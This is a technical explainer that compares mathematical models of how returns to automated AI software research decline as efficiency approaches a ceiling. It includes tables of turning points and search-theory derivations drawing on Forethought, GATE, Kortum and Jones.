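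With GATE's default λ of 0.14 and returns of 1.25, the loop would never accelerate. These values make e only 0.028, so acceleration would end 15.5 OOMs below the ceiling, and Epoch's range for headroom goes up to only 12 OOMs. Part of the reason is that Epoch gets 0.14 by multiplying 0.4 for research effort by 0.35 for price effects. The price factor seems out of place when the new researchers are copies of an AI running on existing chips. Without it, and with returns still at 1.25, the loop needs more than 5.4 OOMs of headroom to accelerate. Epoch's default of 4 is still too low, but a ceiling 12 OOMs up would allow 6.6 OOMs of acceleration. Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, is also one of the two authors who doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than an OOM.

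### Why two straight lines disagree

Both forms make software improvements harder to find as the ceiling approaches, so we can compare them by their effect on β. In the falling-returns form, r is r0 × (1 − x) and p is constant, so

effective β = β / (1 − x)

In the growth-penalty form, the multiplier 1 − x also makes the pace fall as S rises, and this adds to the difficulty:

effective β = β + 1 / (D × ln 10 × (1 − x))

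Falling returns multiply the difficulty by a factor that equals 1 at the start, when x is 0, while the growth penalty adds to the difficulty and is already 0.039 at that point in the benchmark case. At r0 = 1.2, β is 0.25 and p is 0.3, so the loop starts with a margin of 0.05, and the penalty uses up most of it. At r0 = 1.1, the margin is 0.027, which is smaller than the penalty.

Dividing p by the effective β gives the returns that the loop actually has at each point.

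| Share of headroom covered | r0 = 2.4, falling returns | r0 = 2.4, growth penalty | r0 = 1.2, falling returns | r0 = 1.2, growth penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.40 | 1.82 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| 25% | 1.80 | 1.69 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.47 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The growth penalty lowers returns more at first, and the falling-returns form lowers them more later. The two effects are equal once software has gained 1/(β × ln 10) OOMs, wherever the ceiling is. That is 1.7 OOMs at r0 = 1.2, 3.5 at 2.4 and 5.2 at 3.6. In all three cases acceleration ends after that point, so it ends sooner under the falling-returns form. When r0 is below about 1.18, acceleration lasts longer under the falling-returns form, because the growth penalty's larger early effect determines which ends first.

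### Why p now matters

When the ceiling lowers returns, p does not affect the turning point once r0 is fixed. The growth penalty, however, adds the same amount to β whatever the size of p and β. A loop with a small p has only a small margin between p and β, so this fixed addition can eliminate it. The table again assumes 11 OOMs of headroom and covers Forethought's range for p.

| Starting returns (r0) | Falling returns, any p | Growth penalty, p = 0.15 | Growth penalty, p = 0.3 | Growth penalty, p = 0.6 |
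|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 OOMs | none | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 2.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 3.6 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

In every row, the growth-penalty form gives less acceleration than the falling-returns form at p = 0.15 and more at p = 0.6, so neither form is always the more optimistic one. Under the growth penalty, the weak evidence for p makes the length of the acceleration uncertain as well as its peak speed.

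### Which r has the historical record measured?

Some of the disagreement comes from what r0 means. In the growth-penalty form, r0 is the ratio p/β without the ceiling's effect. A researcher who measured returns on the day ASARA arrived would get a value that includes that effect. In the benchmark loop with r0 = 1.2, they would measure 1.04.

Forethought's estimate of 1.2 starts from historical estimates for today's software, and software had a ceiling then too. If 1.2 is the r measured at ASARA, the underlying ratio must be higher, about 1.43. The loop then accelerates for 6.1 OOMs instead of 2.3. The threshold of 1.15 also no longer applies, because the measured r already includes the penalty. If the measured r is 2.4, the acceleration lasts for 9.0 OOMs, and if it is 3.6, for 9.3.

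For the median case, this measurement question matters more than the choice between the two forms. It is also a reason to prefer the second reading, since r0 is only useful in a forecast if someone can connect it to data. But the first reading is the direct way to apply Epoch's penalty to an existing estimate of returns, and a modeller could easily do that without noticing that they had counted the ceiling twice.

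### Peak speed and the last order of magnitude

A longer acceleration does not always lead to a higher top speed. When r0, the ratio without the ceiling, is 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6, the growth-penalty loop peaks at 1.03, 7 and 16 times its starting pace, while the falling-returns formula gives peaks of 1.1, 5 and 16. At 3.6, the growth-penalty loop accelerates for an extra order of magnitude but ends up no faster, because the penalty slows it from the start.

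The larger difference comes after the peak. At r0 = 2.4, the falling-returns loop is faster for the first 6 OOMs, but never by more than about a fifth. One OOM below the ceiling, it has slowed to about half its starting pace, while the growth-penalty loop is still at 5 times its starting pace. Near the ceiling, each halving of the remaining distance halves the growth-penalty loop's pace, but at this r0 it cuts the falling-returns loop's pace to about a ninth.

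## What if returns stay high until the ceiling is near, or drop long before it?

Both rules so far make the strong assumption that the ceiling has an effect from the first OOM, because each depends on how much of the logarithmic distance software has covered. Halfway through an 11-OOM improvement, software is still about 300,000 times less efficient than the ceiling allows, yet the falling-returns form has already halved r. Forethought thinks returns could instead stay high until the last OOM, or drop steeply while software is still far from the ceiling.

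Whatever shape the decline takes, acceleration ends when r falls to 1, having lost a share 1 − 1/r0 of its starting value, r0. That loss is 17% if r0 is 1.2, 58% if it is 2.4 and 72% if it is 3.6. The important difference between shapes is how many OOMs pass before r falls that far. The turning points and speeds below were calculated for this reference unless the text credits a source. The calculations use the benchmark case, with 11 OOMs of headroom, p at 0.3 and a first doubling that takes 11.4 days.

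### Constant returns up to a wall

In the simplest alternative, r stays at r0 until software hits the ceiling and then drops to zero:

r = r0 while S is below Smax, and 0 at Smax

If r0 is above 1, progress accelerates through all 11 orders of magnitude. At r0 = 2.4, software reaches the ceiling and stops improving on about day 99. Just before that, it is doubling about every three hours, 84 times as fast as at the start.

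A literal wall is hard to believe, because improvements would have to stay no harder to find than usual until the last one. But a projection that holds r constant implies either a wall or no ceiling at all. Tadepalli, for example, holds the returns to efficiency and capability constant at every level of technology, and says this is an assumption.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, from three subfields of AI research, and they project a tenfold faster pace on the assumption that r stays in that range. With p at 0.3, a tenfold rise in pace takes 7 orders of magnitude of software progress if r is 1.9, and 20 if r is 1.2. The figure of 20 is above Forethought's entire range for the headroom. Doubling p to 0.6 would halve both figures, but returns would still have to hold through a lot of software progress that nobody has made yet.

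A distant ceiling leaves room for large efficiency gains, but it doesn't show that returns will stay high along the way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that the software loop must plateau, but puts the upper bound very far from current levels. It estimates that language models learn roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans, and it expects the limit to lie well beyond the human brain. From this it concludes that a software feedback loop could bring another million-fold gain in effective training compute within the same decade. Whether the loop can achieve that gain so quickly depends on how r changes as efficiency rises.

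### Returns that fall only near the top

A smoother version of the same idea ties r to the level of software instead of its logarithm:

r = r0 × (1 − S/Smax)

Two OOMs below the ceiling, S is 1% of Smax and r has fallen by 1%. One OOM below, r has fallen by 10%. This is close to Forethought's suggestion that returns might hold until the last OOM.

Acceleration ends when S/Smax reaches 1 − 1/r0, so

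OOMs of acceleration = D + log10(1 − 1/r0)

The logarithm is negative, and it is small unless r0 is very close to 1. The turning points are 10.2, 10.8 and 10.9 OOMs for r0 values of 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6. Under this rule, as long as r0 is above 1, its size barely affects where acceleration ends.

The initial returns to efficiency, r0, also affect how much progress speeds up. Tadepalli's central estimate of these returns is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If r0 were 1.07, progress would accelerate over 9.8 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains under the late-decline form and over 0.7 under the falling-returns form. But over those 9.8 orders of magnitude, the pace would rise only about one and a half times, which hardly differs from steady exponential growth.

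Ord suggests a related rule, borrowed from population growth. The logistic equation takes exponential growth and subtracts a damping term that is tiny at first and dominates near the limit. Ord proposes doing the same to faster-than-exponential growth, which in the notation used here gives

growth rate of S = constant × S^e × (1 − (S/Smax)^(1 + e))

where e is p(1 − 1/r0), as before. The damping multiplies the pace directly, as in *GATE*, but it depends on the level of software and so stays negligible for most of the climb. Acceleration ends after 9.7, 10.2 and 10.3 OOMs. Ord offers this as one possible model of saturation and does not claim that software will follow it. He also points out that damping could come from the strain of a system's growing size or complexity, which could halt the climb long before anyone reaches an optimal design.

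Chips are the best-known precedent for a very long run of improvement. In the online discussion of Forethought's model, a reader estimated that the cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson called this a great example, but replied that chips had started from a point much worse than what evolution had produced. The example is also better evidence of large room for improvement than of steady returns. According to Chan and colleagues, computer hardware is one of the fields where the same rate of progress has needed substantially more research labour over time.

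### Returns that fall early

To model the opposite case, r can fall steeply at first and then flatten out:

r = r0 × (1 − x)^3

As before, x is the share of the headroom covered, in OOMs. Halfway to the ceiling, r is an eighth of its starting value. It reaches 1 when

x = 1 − r0^(−1/3)

which gives 0.6, 2.8 and 3.8 OOMs of acceleration. The exponent of 3 is only an illustration, and no source proposes one. With an exponent of 2, the figures would be 1.0, 3.9 and 5.2.

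The early turning point is only part of the difference. At r0 = 1.2, software gains its first 3 OOMs in about four and a half months and reaches 5 after about three years, but the sixth takes more than sixty years, so a million-fold gain within a decade would be out of reach. In the falling-returns form, software reaches 6 OOMs on day 245, although the ceiling is 11 OOMs away in both cases.

Forethought traces a possible early decline to a shortage of large experiments. Its estimate of r0 already includes two deductions of this kind. After allowing for smarter models and post-training improvements, Forethought put r at about 4, then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware would be fixed. In recent years, each larger generation of hardware has let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, and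 some of the progress may have come from easy gains that a fixed stock of chips would not offer. To estimate the second cut, Forethought compared two estimates of how fast efficiency doubles in image recognition, 9 months from Epoch and 16 months from OpenAI, whose method tracks a fixed level of capability.

Both deductions lower r once, at the start. A shortage of experiments could also get worse as the loop runs. After 3 OOMs of software progress, a thousand times as much AI labour is competing for the same chips. Forethought's equations handle this by assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experimental computing power. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and at 1 the contribution of thinking to progress stays at a half however large the workforce becomes. Forethought flags this as an important assumption. If the elasticity were 0.8,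 the contribution of labour would shrink as labour grew, and r would follow

r = 2 × r0 / (1 + (S/S0)^0.25)

where S0 is the starting level of software. Acceleration would then end after 0.6, 2.3 and 3.2 OOMs, slightly sooner than under the cubic rule. The difficulty exponent β never changes in this calculation, and there is no ceiling in it. r falls because p does. So a modest departure from one of Forethought's assumptions is enough to produce an early decline.

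It is unclear whether experiments will be that scarce, and Chan and colleagues conclude that only more data can settle the question. They report that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. Small experiments may show little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and more research might improve the extrapolation.

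Training data might run short in a similar way. Davidson agreed with a reader that neglect of data was one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most thinking about the intelligence explosion. AI systems would have to generate their own data, and they are unlikely to find another source as easy to use as the internet. He also thought abundant AI labour could write training material for the skills that most need work, which internet text teaches poorly. If that worked, returns would decline later.

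Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat falling returns as the likely case. In their model, the strength of the feedback loop depends on elasticities that can change over time, so acceleration may not last, and the result may be a growth spurt. They list shortages of human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, inference or training as possible causes of a slowdown. They also think AI's contribution to research has been rising lately. A curve that only falls therefore describes what happens after full automation, and may fit the years before it badly.

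Davidson has argued that his own straight-line model could be too aggressive. In the online discussion, he wrote that even an r of 4 today would be weak evidence that r stays above 1 until software is very near its limits. If the limits were 15 OOMs away, he thought there would be a good chance of r dropping below 1 after a few OOMs. With those numbers, the falling-returns form gives 11.2 OOMs of acceleration and the cubic rule gives 5.6. For acceleration to end after 3 OOMs, the exponent would have to be about 6, so the cubic rule is milder than the early decline he had in mind.

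Elsewhere in the discussion, Davidson thought there was a good chance that r would fall below 1 during 10 OOMs of progress, even if it started above 1. The straight line already implies this in the benchmark case, where r0 would have to be 11 for acceleration to last for 10 OOMs, so this remark, unlike the first, is not a criticism of the shape.

### A drift towards other fields

Returns could also fall for a reason unrelated to any limit. Forethought notes that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, and suggests that software may come to resemble the average field. It uses this argument to justify lowering r from today's 1.7 to 1.2 at ASARA, although it calculates the size of the reduction by assuming that r declines in a straight line to zero. The argument itself doesn't imply that r will reach zero.

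A rule that follows the argument more closely moves r towards a long-run value, r∞:

r = r∞ + (r0 − r∞) × 2^(−g/h)

Here g is the number of OOMs gained, and h is the number of OOMs over which the gap between r and r∞ halves. If r∞ is 1 or more, the drift never ends the acceleration. If it is below 1, acceleration ends at

g = h × log2((r0 − r∞) / (1 − r∞))

Neither r∞ nor h has a published estimate. As an illustration, if r∞ is 0.5 and h is 5, r falls by about 0.17 per OOM when it is 1.7, which matches the rate Forethought uses. Acceleration then lasts for 2.4, 9.6 and 13.2 OOMs at r0 = 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6. The last figure is above the benchmark ceiling, so at r0 = 3.6 software would reach its limit before r fell to 1. With h at 3, acceleration lasts for 1.5, 5.8 and 7.9 OOMs, close to the 1.8, 6.4 and 7.9 of the falling-returns form. A model with no ceiling can therefore have nearly the same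 turning points as one whose returns reach zero at 11 OOMs.

The evidence for a drift is thin. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the rate of new discoveries does not rise in proportion to the level of technology, so steady growth needs ever more research. But they report that software fails this test too, and the test leaves out the extra labour that better AI supplies, so it doesn't show that other fields have a lower r. Davidson's 2023 estimates gave hardware research about four times the returns of software research, so r would rise if software came to resemble chip design. The drift argument depends on which fields count as typical, and on whether the high returns measured in software reflect a young field that will mature.

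### One formula for several shapes

The straight line and the late decline look like rival theories, but a single formula contains both:

r = r0 × (1 − (S/Smax)^k) / (1 − (S0/Smax)^k)

The denominator only ensures that r equals r0 at the start. When k = 1, the denominator differs from 1 by one part in a hundred billion, so the formula is almost exactly the late decline. As k approaches zero, (S/Smax)^k approaches 1 + k × ln(S/Smax). The 1s and the k's cancel, leaving ln(Smax/S) / ln(Smax/S0), which is the share of the logarithmic distance to the ceiling that remains. This is the falling-returns form. A very large k gives the wall, and a negative k gives an early decline.

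For positive k, 1/k is roughly the number of OOMs from the ceiling at which returns start to suffer, because (S/Smax)^k is 10% at that distance. With k at 1 the ceiling begins to matter one OOM away, and with k at 0.3 a little over three OOMs away. The turning point is

OOMs of acceleration = D + log10(1 − (1 − 10^(−kD)) / r0) / k

| k | Share of r0 left halfway to the ceiling | r0 = 1.2 | r0 = 2.4 | r0 = 3.6 |
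|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.13 (close to the cubic rule) | 16% | 0.6 OOMs | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Near 0 (straight line) | 50% | 1.8 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 4.7 | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 8.4 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| 1 (late decline) | almost 100% | 10.2 | 10.8 | 10.9 |
| Very large (wall) | 100% | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Small changes in k near zero have large effects. Raising k from 0 to 0.1 adds 2.9 OOMs of acceleration at r0 = 1.2, more than the straight line gives in total. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 adds only 1.8 OOMs.

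When people do the research and their cumulative input grows exponentially, software grows at a rate proportional to r, and the same formula produces two familiar growth curves. If r falls in a straight line, the distance to the ceiling in OOMs shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, which gives the Gompertz curve. If r follows the late decline, the result is the logistic curve that biologists use for populations in a limited habitat.

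Suppose software initially improves by one OOM a year and the ceiling is 11 OOMs up. After three years, the Gompertz curve has reached 2.6 OOMs and the logistic curve 3.0. After eleven years, they have reached 7.0 and 10.7. The curves stay close early on and separate later, and an intelligence explosion would pass through the later part much faster than human researchers would.

### How the turning points compare

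The table lists all the forms in order of how long acceleration lasts at r0 = 2.4. The last column gives each form's top speed at that r0, as a multiple of the pace when ASARA arrives.

| Form | Rule | r0 = 1.2 | r0 = 2.4 | r0 = 3.6 | Peak pace at r0 = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | r constant until the ceiling | 11 OOMs | 11 | 11 | 84 |
| Late decline | r = r0(1 − S/Smax) | 10.2 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 69 |
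| Logistic damping (Ord) | pace × (1 − (S/Smax)^(1 + e)) | 9.7 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 54 |
| Drift to 0.5, gap halves every 5 OOMs | no ceiling | 2.4 | 9.6 | 13.2 (above the ceiling) | 8 |
| Growth penalty (*GATE*) | pace × (1 − x) | 2.3 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 7 |
| Falling returns (Forethought) | r = r0(1 − x) | 1.8 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 5 |
| Drift to 0.5, gap halves every 3 OOMs | no ceiling | 1.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 3.5 |
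| Early decline | r = r0(1 − x)^3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2 |

The result depends most on whether the ceiling acts through the level of software or through its logarithm. Rules based on the level leave returns almost unchanged for 9 or 10 OOMs, while rules based on the logarithm start lowering them at once. At r0 = 1.2, r has to lose only a sixth of its value before acceleration ends, and the choice of shape moves that turning point from 0.6 OOMs to 11. By comparison, raising the headroom from 6 to 16 OOMs with a straight-line decline moves it only from 1.0 to 2.7. At r0 = 3.6, r has further to fall, so the choice of shape changes the turning point by a smaller factor, about three.

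The shape of the decline also determines how much the headroom estimate matters. In the wall, late-decline and logistic forms, as under the growth penalty, each extra OOM of headroom adds a full OOM of acceleration. In the early-decline form it adds only 0.06 OOMs at r0 = 1.2 and 0.35 at r0 = 3.6, so a modeller who expects an early decline can be wrong about the ceiling by several OOMs with little effect on the turning point. But a modeller who expects returns to hold needs a good estimate of the ceiling, which is the input with the weakest support.

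## Do theories of how ideas are found favour one shape of decline?

Modellers chose the rules described so far for their simplicity rather than deriving them from how research works. In an older family of economic models, the shape of returns follows from how researchers find ideas. Each piece of research is a draw from a distribution of possible techniques, and people use the best one found so far. Returns then depend on how quickly techniques become rarer towards the top of the distribution, called its upper tail.

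### Keeping the best of many draws

*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) took the idea from the history of sugarcane breeding. A breeding station in Barbados grew seedlings from random crosses and kept the best. It released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. The crosses still came from the same population, but a new seedling had to beat a much better existing variety.

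In their model, yields follow an exponential distribution, so very high yields are rare. Each extra trial raises the expected best yield, but by less than the one before. At some point another trial costs more than it is worth, and research stops.

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves that in such models, after K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, apart from some random variation. This holds for any continuous distribution of draws. Similarly, if a town has recorded temperatures for K days and the climate is stable, the chance that today is the hottest so far is 1 in K.

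Under this rule, the typical best efficiency after K draws is the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/K, so it depends on the tail of the distribution. If research is counted in draws, r is the percentage by which that efficiency level rises when K rises by 1%.

### Tails without a ceiling

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used a search model to explain why research and productivity had both grown while patenting stayed flat. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), works backwards from those trends. If patents arrive at a constant rate and productivity grows at a constant rate, the average patent must be the same percentage improvement however good the existing technique is. Only the Pareto distribution has that property. Its tail is a power law, so the chance that a draw exceeds efficiency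 S is

S^(−1/m)

Setting this equal to 1/K gives S = K^m, so r equals m at every level of technology. Returns are therefore constant if the power-law tail never ends. In the econometric studies of research and productivity that Kortum cites, m is generally below 0.1, which is less than a tenth of Forethought's median r for software.

Learning curves, in which a product's cost falls as a power of the number of units made, have a similar explanation. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, derives them from random search within a fixed population of techniques. He also accounts for the slow start, irregular steps and eventual end of cost reduction that manufacturers observe. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so it has a ceiling only if cost has a minimum above zero. The power law has no such minimum, because cost keeps falling towards zero as more units are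 made.

With an exponential distribution, by contrast, the best draw grows with the logarithm of K, so r is 1/ln K, or about 0.14 after a thousand draws and 0.07 after a million. This seems to rule out a fixed exponential distribution for software. Forethought starts from Epoch's finding that the training efficiency of computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. A fixed exponential distribution could give an r of 1.4 only if researchers had made about two draws in total.

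Jones gets steady growth from thin tails by counting combinations. If every idea is a recipe and researchers have explored all the recipes that N ingredients allow, they have made 2^N draws. The best draw then grows in proportion to N, so steady growth in N gives steady growth in productivity. Returns are constant again, at a level that depends on how research produces new ingredients. The economist George Akerlof reportedly objected, when Paul Romer presented similar calculations, that most combinations would be like chicken ice cream. Jones's model allows for that, since most of its recipes are poor and only the best one counts.

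If the 2^N combinations are draws from a distribution with a thicker tail, such as a Pareto, growth explodes even with a fixed share of human researchers. The two accounts also differ on the flow of valuable ideas. Kortum's implies a constant flow, and he found no upward trend in domestic patenting in the United States, France, Germany or Britain, though Japan's had risen. Jones's implies a growing flow of smaller ideas, and he reports that annual counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially. None of this evidence is about software, and neither author puts a ceiling on what research can find.

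### A bounded tail gives a straight line

Jones notes that his theorem also covers distributions with a highest possible value. The derivation below, which is this reference's own, applies that result to a software ceiling.

Let y be the remaining distance to the ceiling in natural logarithms, ln(Smax/S). Suppose that techniques near the ceiling thin out as a power of that distance, so that a draw lands within y of the ceiling with probability

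c × y^a

where c is a constant and a measures how scarce near-perfect techniques are. Setting this equal to 1/K gives

y = (cK)^(−1/a)

The remaining gap shrinks as cumulative research to the power −1/a. Each 1% increase in K closes 1/a percent of the gap, and whatever the gap loses, the logarithm of efficiency gains. Therefore

r = y/a

At the start, y is D × ln 10, and it falls in proportion to 1 − x, where x is the share of the headroom covered. So r = r0 × (1 − x), with r0 = D × ln 10 / a. This is the falling-returns form, derived from an assumption about ideas.

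The formula can be checked exactly for a uniform distribution. If log efficiency is equally likely to fall anywhere across a range of 11 OOMs, a is 1, and the expected gap after K draws is 11/(K + 1). That gap is 1.1 OOMs after 9 draws and 0.11 OOMs after 99, so about ten times the research leaves a tenth of the gap, as the formula predicts.

Duplicated effort changes the size of r but not the shape of its decline. If doubling the workforce gives only 2^p times as many distinct draws, then r = p × y/a. In the benchmark case, an r0 of 1.2 requires a to be about 6.3, so halving the remaining distance would take 80 times as many draws. An r0 of 2.4 requires a to be about 3.2, so it would take 9 times as many.

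### Starting returns depend on the headroom

In this model r0 is proportional to D, but Forethought draws the two from separate distributions. If a is a fixed fact about software, drawing them separately is a mistake, because a more distant ceiling means higher returns today.

If a makes r0 equal 1.2 when the headroom is 11 OOMs, then r falls to 1 when software is 9.2 OOMs below the ceiling, wherever the ceiling is.

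| Headroom | r0 if a is fixed | OOMs before r reaches 1 | OOMs if r0 is 1.2 regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 0.65 | none | 1.0 |
| 11 OOMs | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 16 OOMs | 1.75 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

Linking the two inputs makes both fizzles and long accelerations more likely than sampling them separately does. But Forethought's defence of drawing r and p separately also applies here, because nobody has measured a. If r0 is known to be 1.2 and the ceiling turns out to be further away, a may be larger, in which case the last column of the table applies. The link matters only to someone whose view of how scarce good techniques are comes from something other than the measured r.

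The derivation also favours a single line from today's software to the ceiling over the two lines that Forethought uses.

### Why acceleration ends before r reaches 1

A second check puts the AI workforce into the search model. Draws arrive at a rate proportional to S^p, and the growth rate of S is r times the growth rate of the stock of draws. Substituting for K gives

growth rate of S = constant × S^p × y^(1 + a)

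The falling-returns form gives the same equation with a different name for the exponent on y, so the two match exactly over the whole path. But the exponent is 1 + a, not a, so the r that governs the loop is p × y/(1 + a). This is a little below the p × y/a that a historian would measure from a growing human workforce.

The historical r differs from the r that sets the speed of the loop because r is falling. The historical r compares software with the whole stock of past research, while the speed of the loop depends on how much harder the next improvement is than the last. With p at 0.3, acceleration ends 1.4 OOMs before the historical r reaches 1, whatever the values of a and D. If Forethought's r0 is a historical measurement, the benchmark turning points for r0 of 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6 fall from 1.8, 6.4 and 7.9 OOMs to 0.4, 5.0 and 6.5, which leaves almost no acceleration in the median case,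 where r0 is 1.2.

### Other bounded tails give other shapes

The straight line depends on the tail thinning as a power of the remaining log distance to the ceiling. Two other bounded tails are just as easy to write down.

Kortum's Pareto tail might continue almost unchanged until it hits the ceiling and stops. The same steps then give

r = p × m × (1 − (S/Smax)^(1/m))

which belongs to the family, met earlier, that runs from the straight line to the late decline, with k equal to 1/m. When p is 0.3, matching an r0 of 1.2 needs a k of about 0.25. Returns hold for most of the climb and fall over the last few OOMs.

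Alternatively, good techniques might become scarce faster than any power of the distance to the ceiling. If the chance of landing within y of the ceiling falls as e^(−c/y), the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of research. r then falls as the square of the remaining share, (1 − x)^2, which is an early decline.

| How techniques thin out near the top | Path of r | r0 = 1.2 | r0 = 2.4 | r0 = 3.6 |
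|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto tail, no ceiling | constant | never reaches 1 | never | never |
| Pareto tail cut off at the ceiling (p = 0.3) | holds, then falls | 7.9 OOMs | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Power of the remaining log distance | straight line | 1.8 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Faster than any power | square of the remaining share | 1.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The figures are the points where the historical r reaches 1, given 11 OOMs of headroom. In the three bounded cases the loop stops accelerating roughly 1 to 1.6 OOMs sooner, and in the last row at r0 = 1.2 it never accelerates.

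Search theory alone does not favour one shape of decline. It replaces a question about r with one about how rare excellent techniques are, which may be easier to think about. It also gives another reason to doubt the wall, which would require a large share of the remaining good techniques to be tied for best.

Under the growth-penalty form, each unit of research near the ceiling removes the same share of the remaining log gap, so the gap shrinks exponentially with research. Independent draws from a bounded power-law tail cannot produce this pattern. They shrink the gap only as a power of research, so each halving takes several times all the research done before.

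Jones's combinations can make the gap to the ceiling shrink exponentially with research. If researchers explore all 2^N recipes from N ingredients and the distribution is bounded, the gap is proportional to 2^(−N/a), so the decline is exponential when N grows in proportion to research. That would give *GATE*'s penalty a theoretical basis near the ceiling, though not far below it. But exploring every recipe would take an enormous number of evaluations, since 40 ingredients make more than a trillion recipes. On a fixed stock of chips, where testing a recipe may mean training a model, drawing one recipe at a time seems more realistic.

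### Software made of many components

A draw in these models is a complete technique. But AI software consists of parts such as architecture, optimiser, data and inference methods, and researchers usually improve one part while keeping the others.

McNerney (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, models a technology as components that each interact with several others. Cost still falls as a power of the number of attempts, but more slowly the more complex the design. In the bounded model, complexity slows progress by raising a. Suppose a design has six parts, each with a uniform spread of log quality, and each draw replaces all six at once. A draw then comes close to the ceiling only if all six parts are good, so a is 6. If researchers could redraw each part separately, a would be 1, and r would be six times as large at the same distance from the ceiling.

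In the six-part example, the straight line is exact only when the remaining gap is smaller than the range of a single part. For the line to hold across 11 OOMs of headroom, each part would have to vary in quality by 11 OOMs on its own. Otherwise r starts above the line and drops towards it, so it falls faster early on.

The curve bends the same way if each part has its own limit. Take two parts whose gains multiply, each 5.5 OOMs below its limit, where the first contributes 2.0 to an r0 of 2.4 and the second contributes 0.4. If research on both grows at the same rate, the first part nears its limit early, and most later gains have to come from the slower second part. Then r reaches 1 after 4.7 OOMs of combined gains, compared with 6.4 if r declines in a straight line.

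Returns fall more steeply when the parts share a computing budget. Suppose nine tenths of the compute goes to a part with an r of 3 and one tenth to a part with an r of 0.5. Overall r starts at 2.75. As the first part comes to need less compute, the second takes up a larger share, and r reaches 1 after only a 16-fold gain, or 1.2 OOMs, even though neither part has a ceiling. If the second part could not improve at all, total efficiency could never rise more than tenfold. Researchers would move effort to the slow part as it began to dominate, which would soften the decline but not remove it.

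### New paradigms

In 1929 the Barbados station began choosing crosses to strengthen particular traits, while continuing its older programme of random crosses. By 1939 the chosen crosses had yielded 14 commercially important varieties. Breeders tested about 1,800 seedlings for each of the first five and 2,700 for each of the next nine, compared with 13,000 per successful variety in the random programme over the same years.

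Evenson and Kislev describe such a change as a new distribution to search. For software, each paradigm would have its own limit below the ultimate ceiling. The value of r would follow a sawtooth path, falling as researchers used up one paradigm and jumping when they found the next.

In the benchmark case with r0 at 2.4, r falls by about 0.22 per OOM. At the same slope, a new paradigm with a limit 5 OOMs higher would add 1.1 to r. If it arrived just as r reached 1, r would stay above 1 for another 5 OOMs. The jump could be larger, because researchers would have made few draws from the new distribution and could quickly double that number.

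Forethought says its model understates the extremes in both directions because it leaves out both the discovery of new paradigms and the exhaustion of the current one. It thinks that fitting 30 years of progress into one year would require either a ceiling about 30 orders of magnitude away or, more likely, a major paradigm shift.

How often new paradigms arrive matters more than how much progress each one allows. In Evenson and Kislev's model, if basic research raises the average quality of the techniques being searched at a constant rate, the technology in use eventually improves at the same rate. More applied research narrows the gap between the technology in use and basic knowledge but doesn't change the long-run rate. If new AI paradigms depended mainly on large experiments, and fixed hardware limited those experiments, a growing AI workforce would exhaust each paradigm faster and then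 wait for the next.

If AI researchers could also find paradigms faster, paradigms would become part of the loop. They would then be draws from a distribution too, and the same question would arise about how that distribution thins out. Jones takes this view of technology in general. He keeps a single fixed distribution and lets old ideas become ingredients of new ones. The set of possible technologies never changes, but the smartphone can't be invented until the telephone and the semiconductor have been.

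Exhaustion also depends on cost. Evenson and Kislev call a technology exhausted when one more trial is worth less than it costs, and note that cheaper research restarts the search. AI labour could therefore revive methods that human researchers abandoned, which would raise the efficiency reached within each paradigm. But cheaper research would not raise r much, because each improvement still takes many more draws once a distribution has been heavily searched.

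### Smarter researchers

Search models usually treat researchers as interchangeable, so one who thinks of twice as many good candidates counts as two ordinary researchers. Forethought already includes that benefit when it converts capability gains into extra copies. The benefit raises r in proportion, and r still declines in a straight line.

The curve changes if weaker researchers cannot think of the best techniques at all. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students would match Alec Radford. In this model, that means the students' distribution would have a lower maximum, which extra draws could not exceed. As software improved, the AI researchers would become smarter and their maximum would rise.

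Suppose the best technique that ASARA could find at first, its reachable limit, is 5 OOMs above its starting software, and the true ceiling is 11 OOMs above that software. Let r start at 2.4 and stay proportional to the number of OOMs left before the reachable limit. If that limit stayed fixed, r would reach 1 after 2.9 OOMs of progress. If it rose by half an OOM for every OOM of progress, r would fall half as fast and reach 1 after 5.8 OOMs. If it rose by a full OOM, r would stay at 2.4 until the limit reached the true ceiling, after 6 OOMs of progress.

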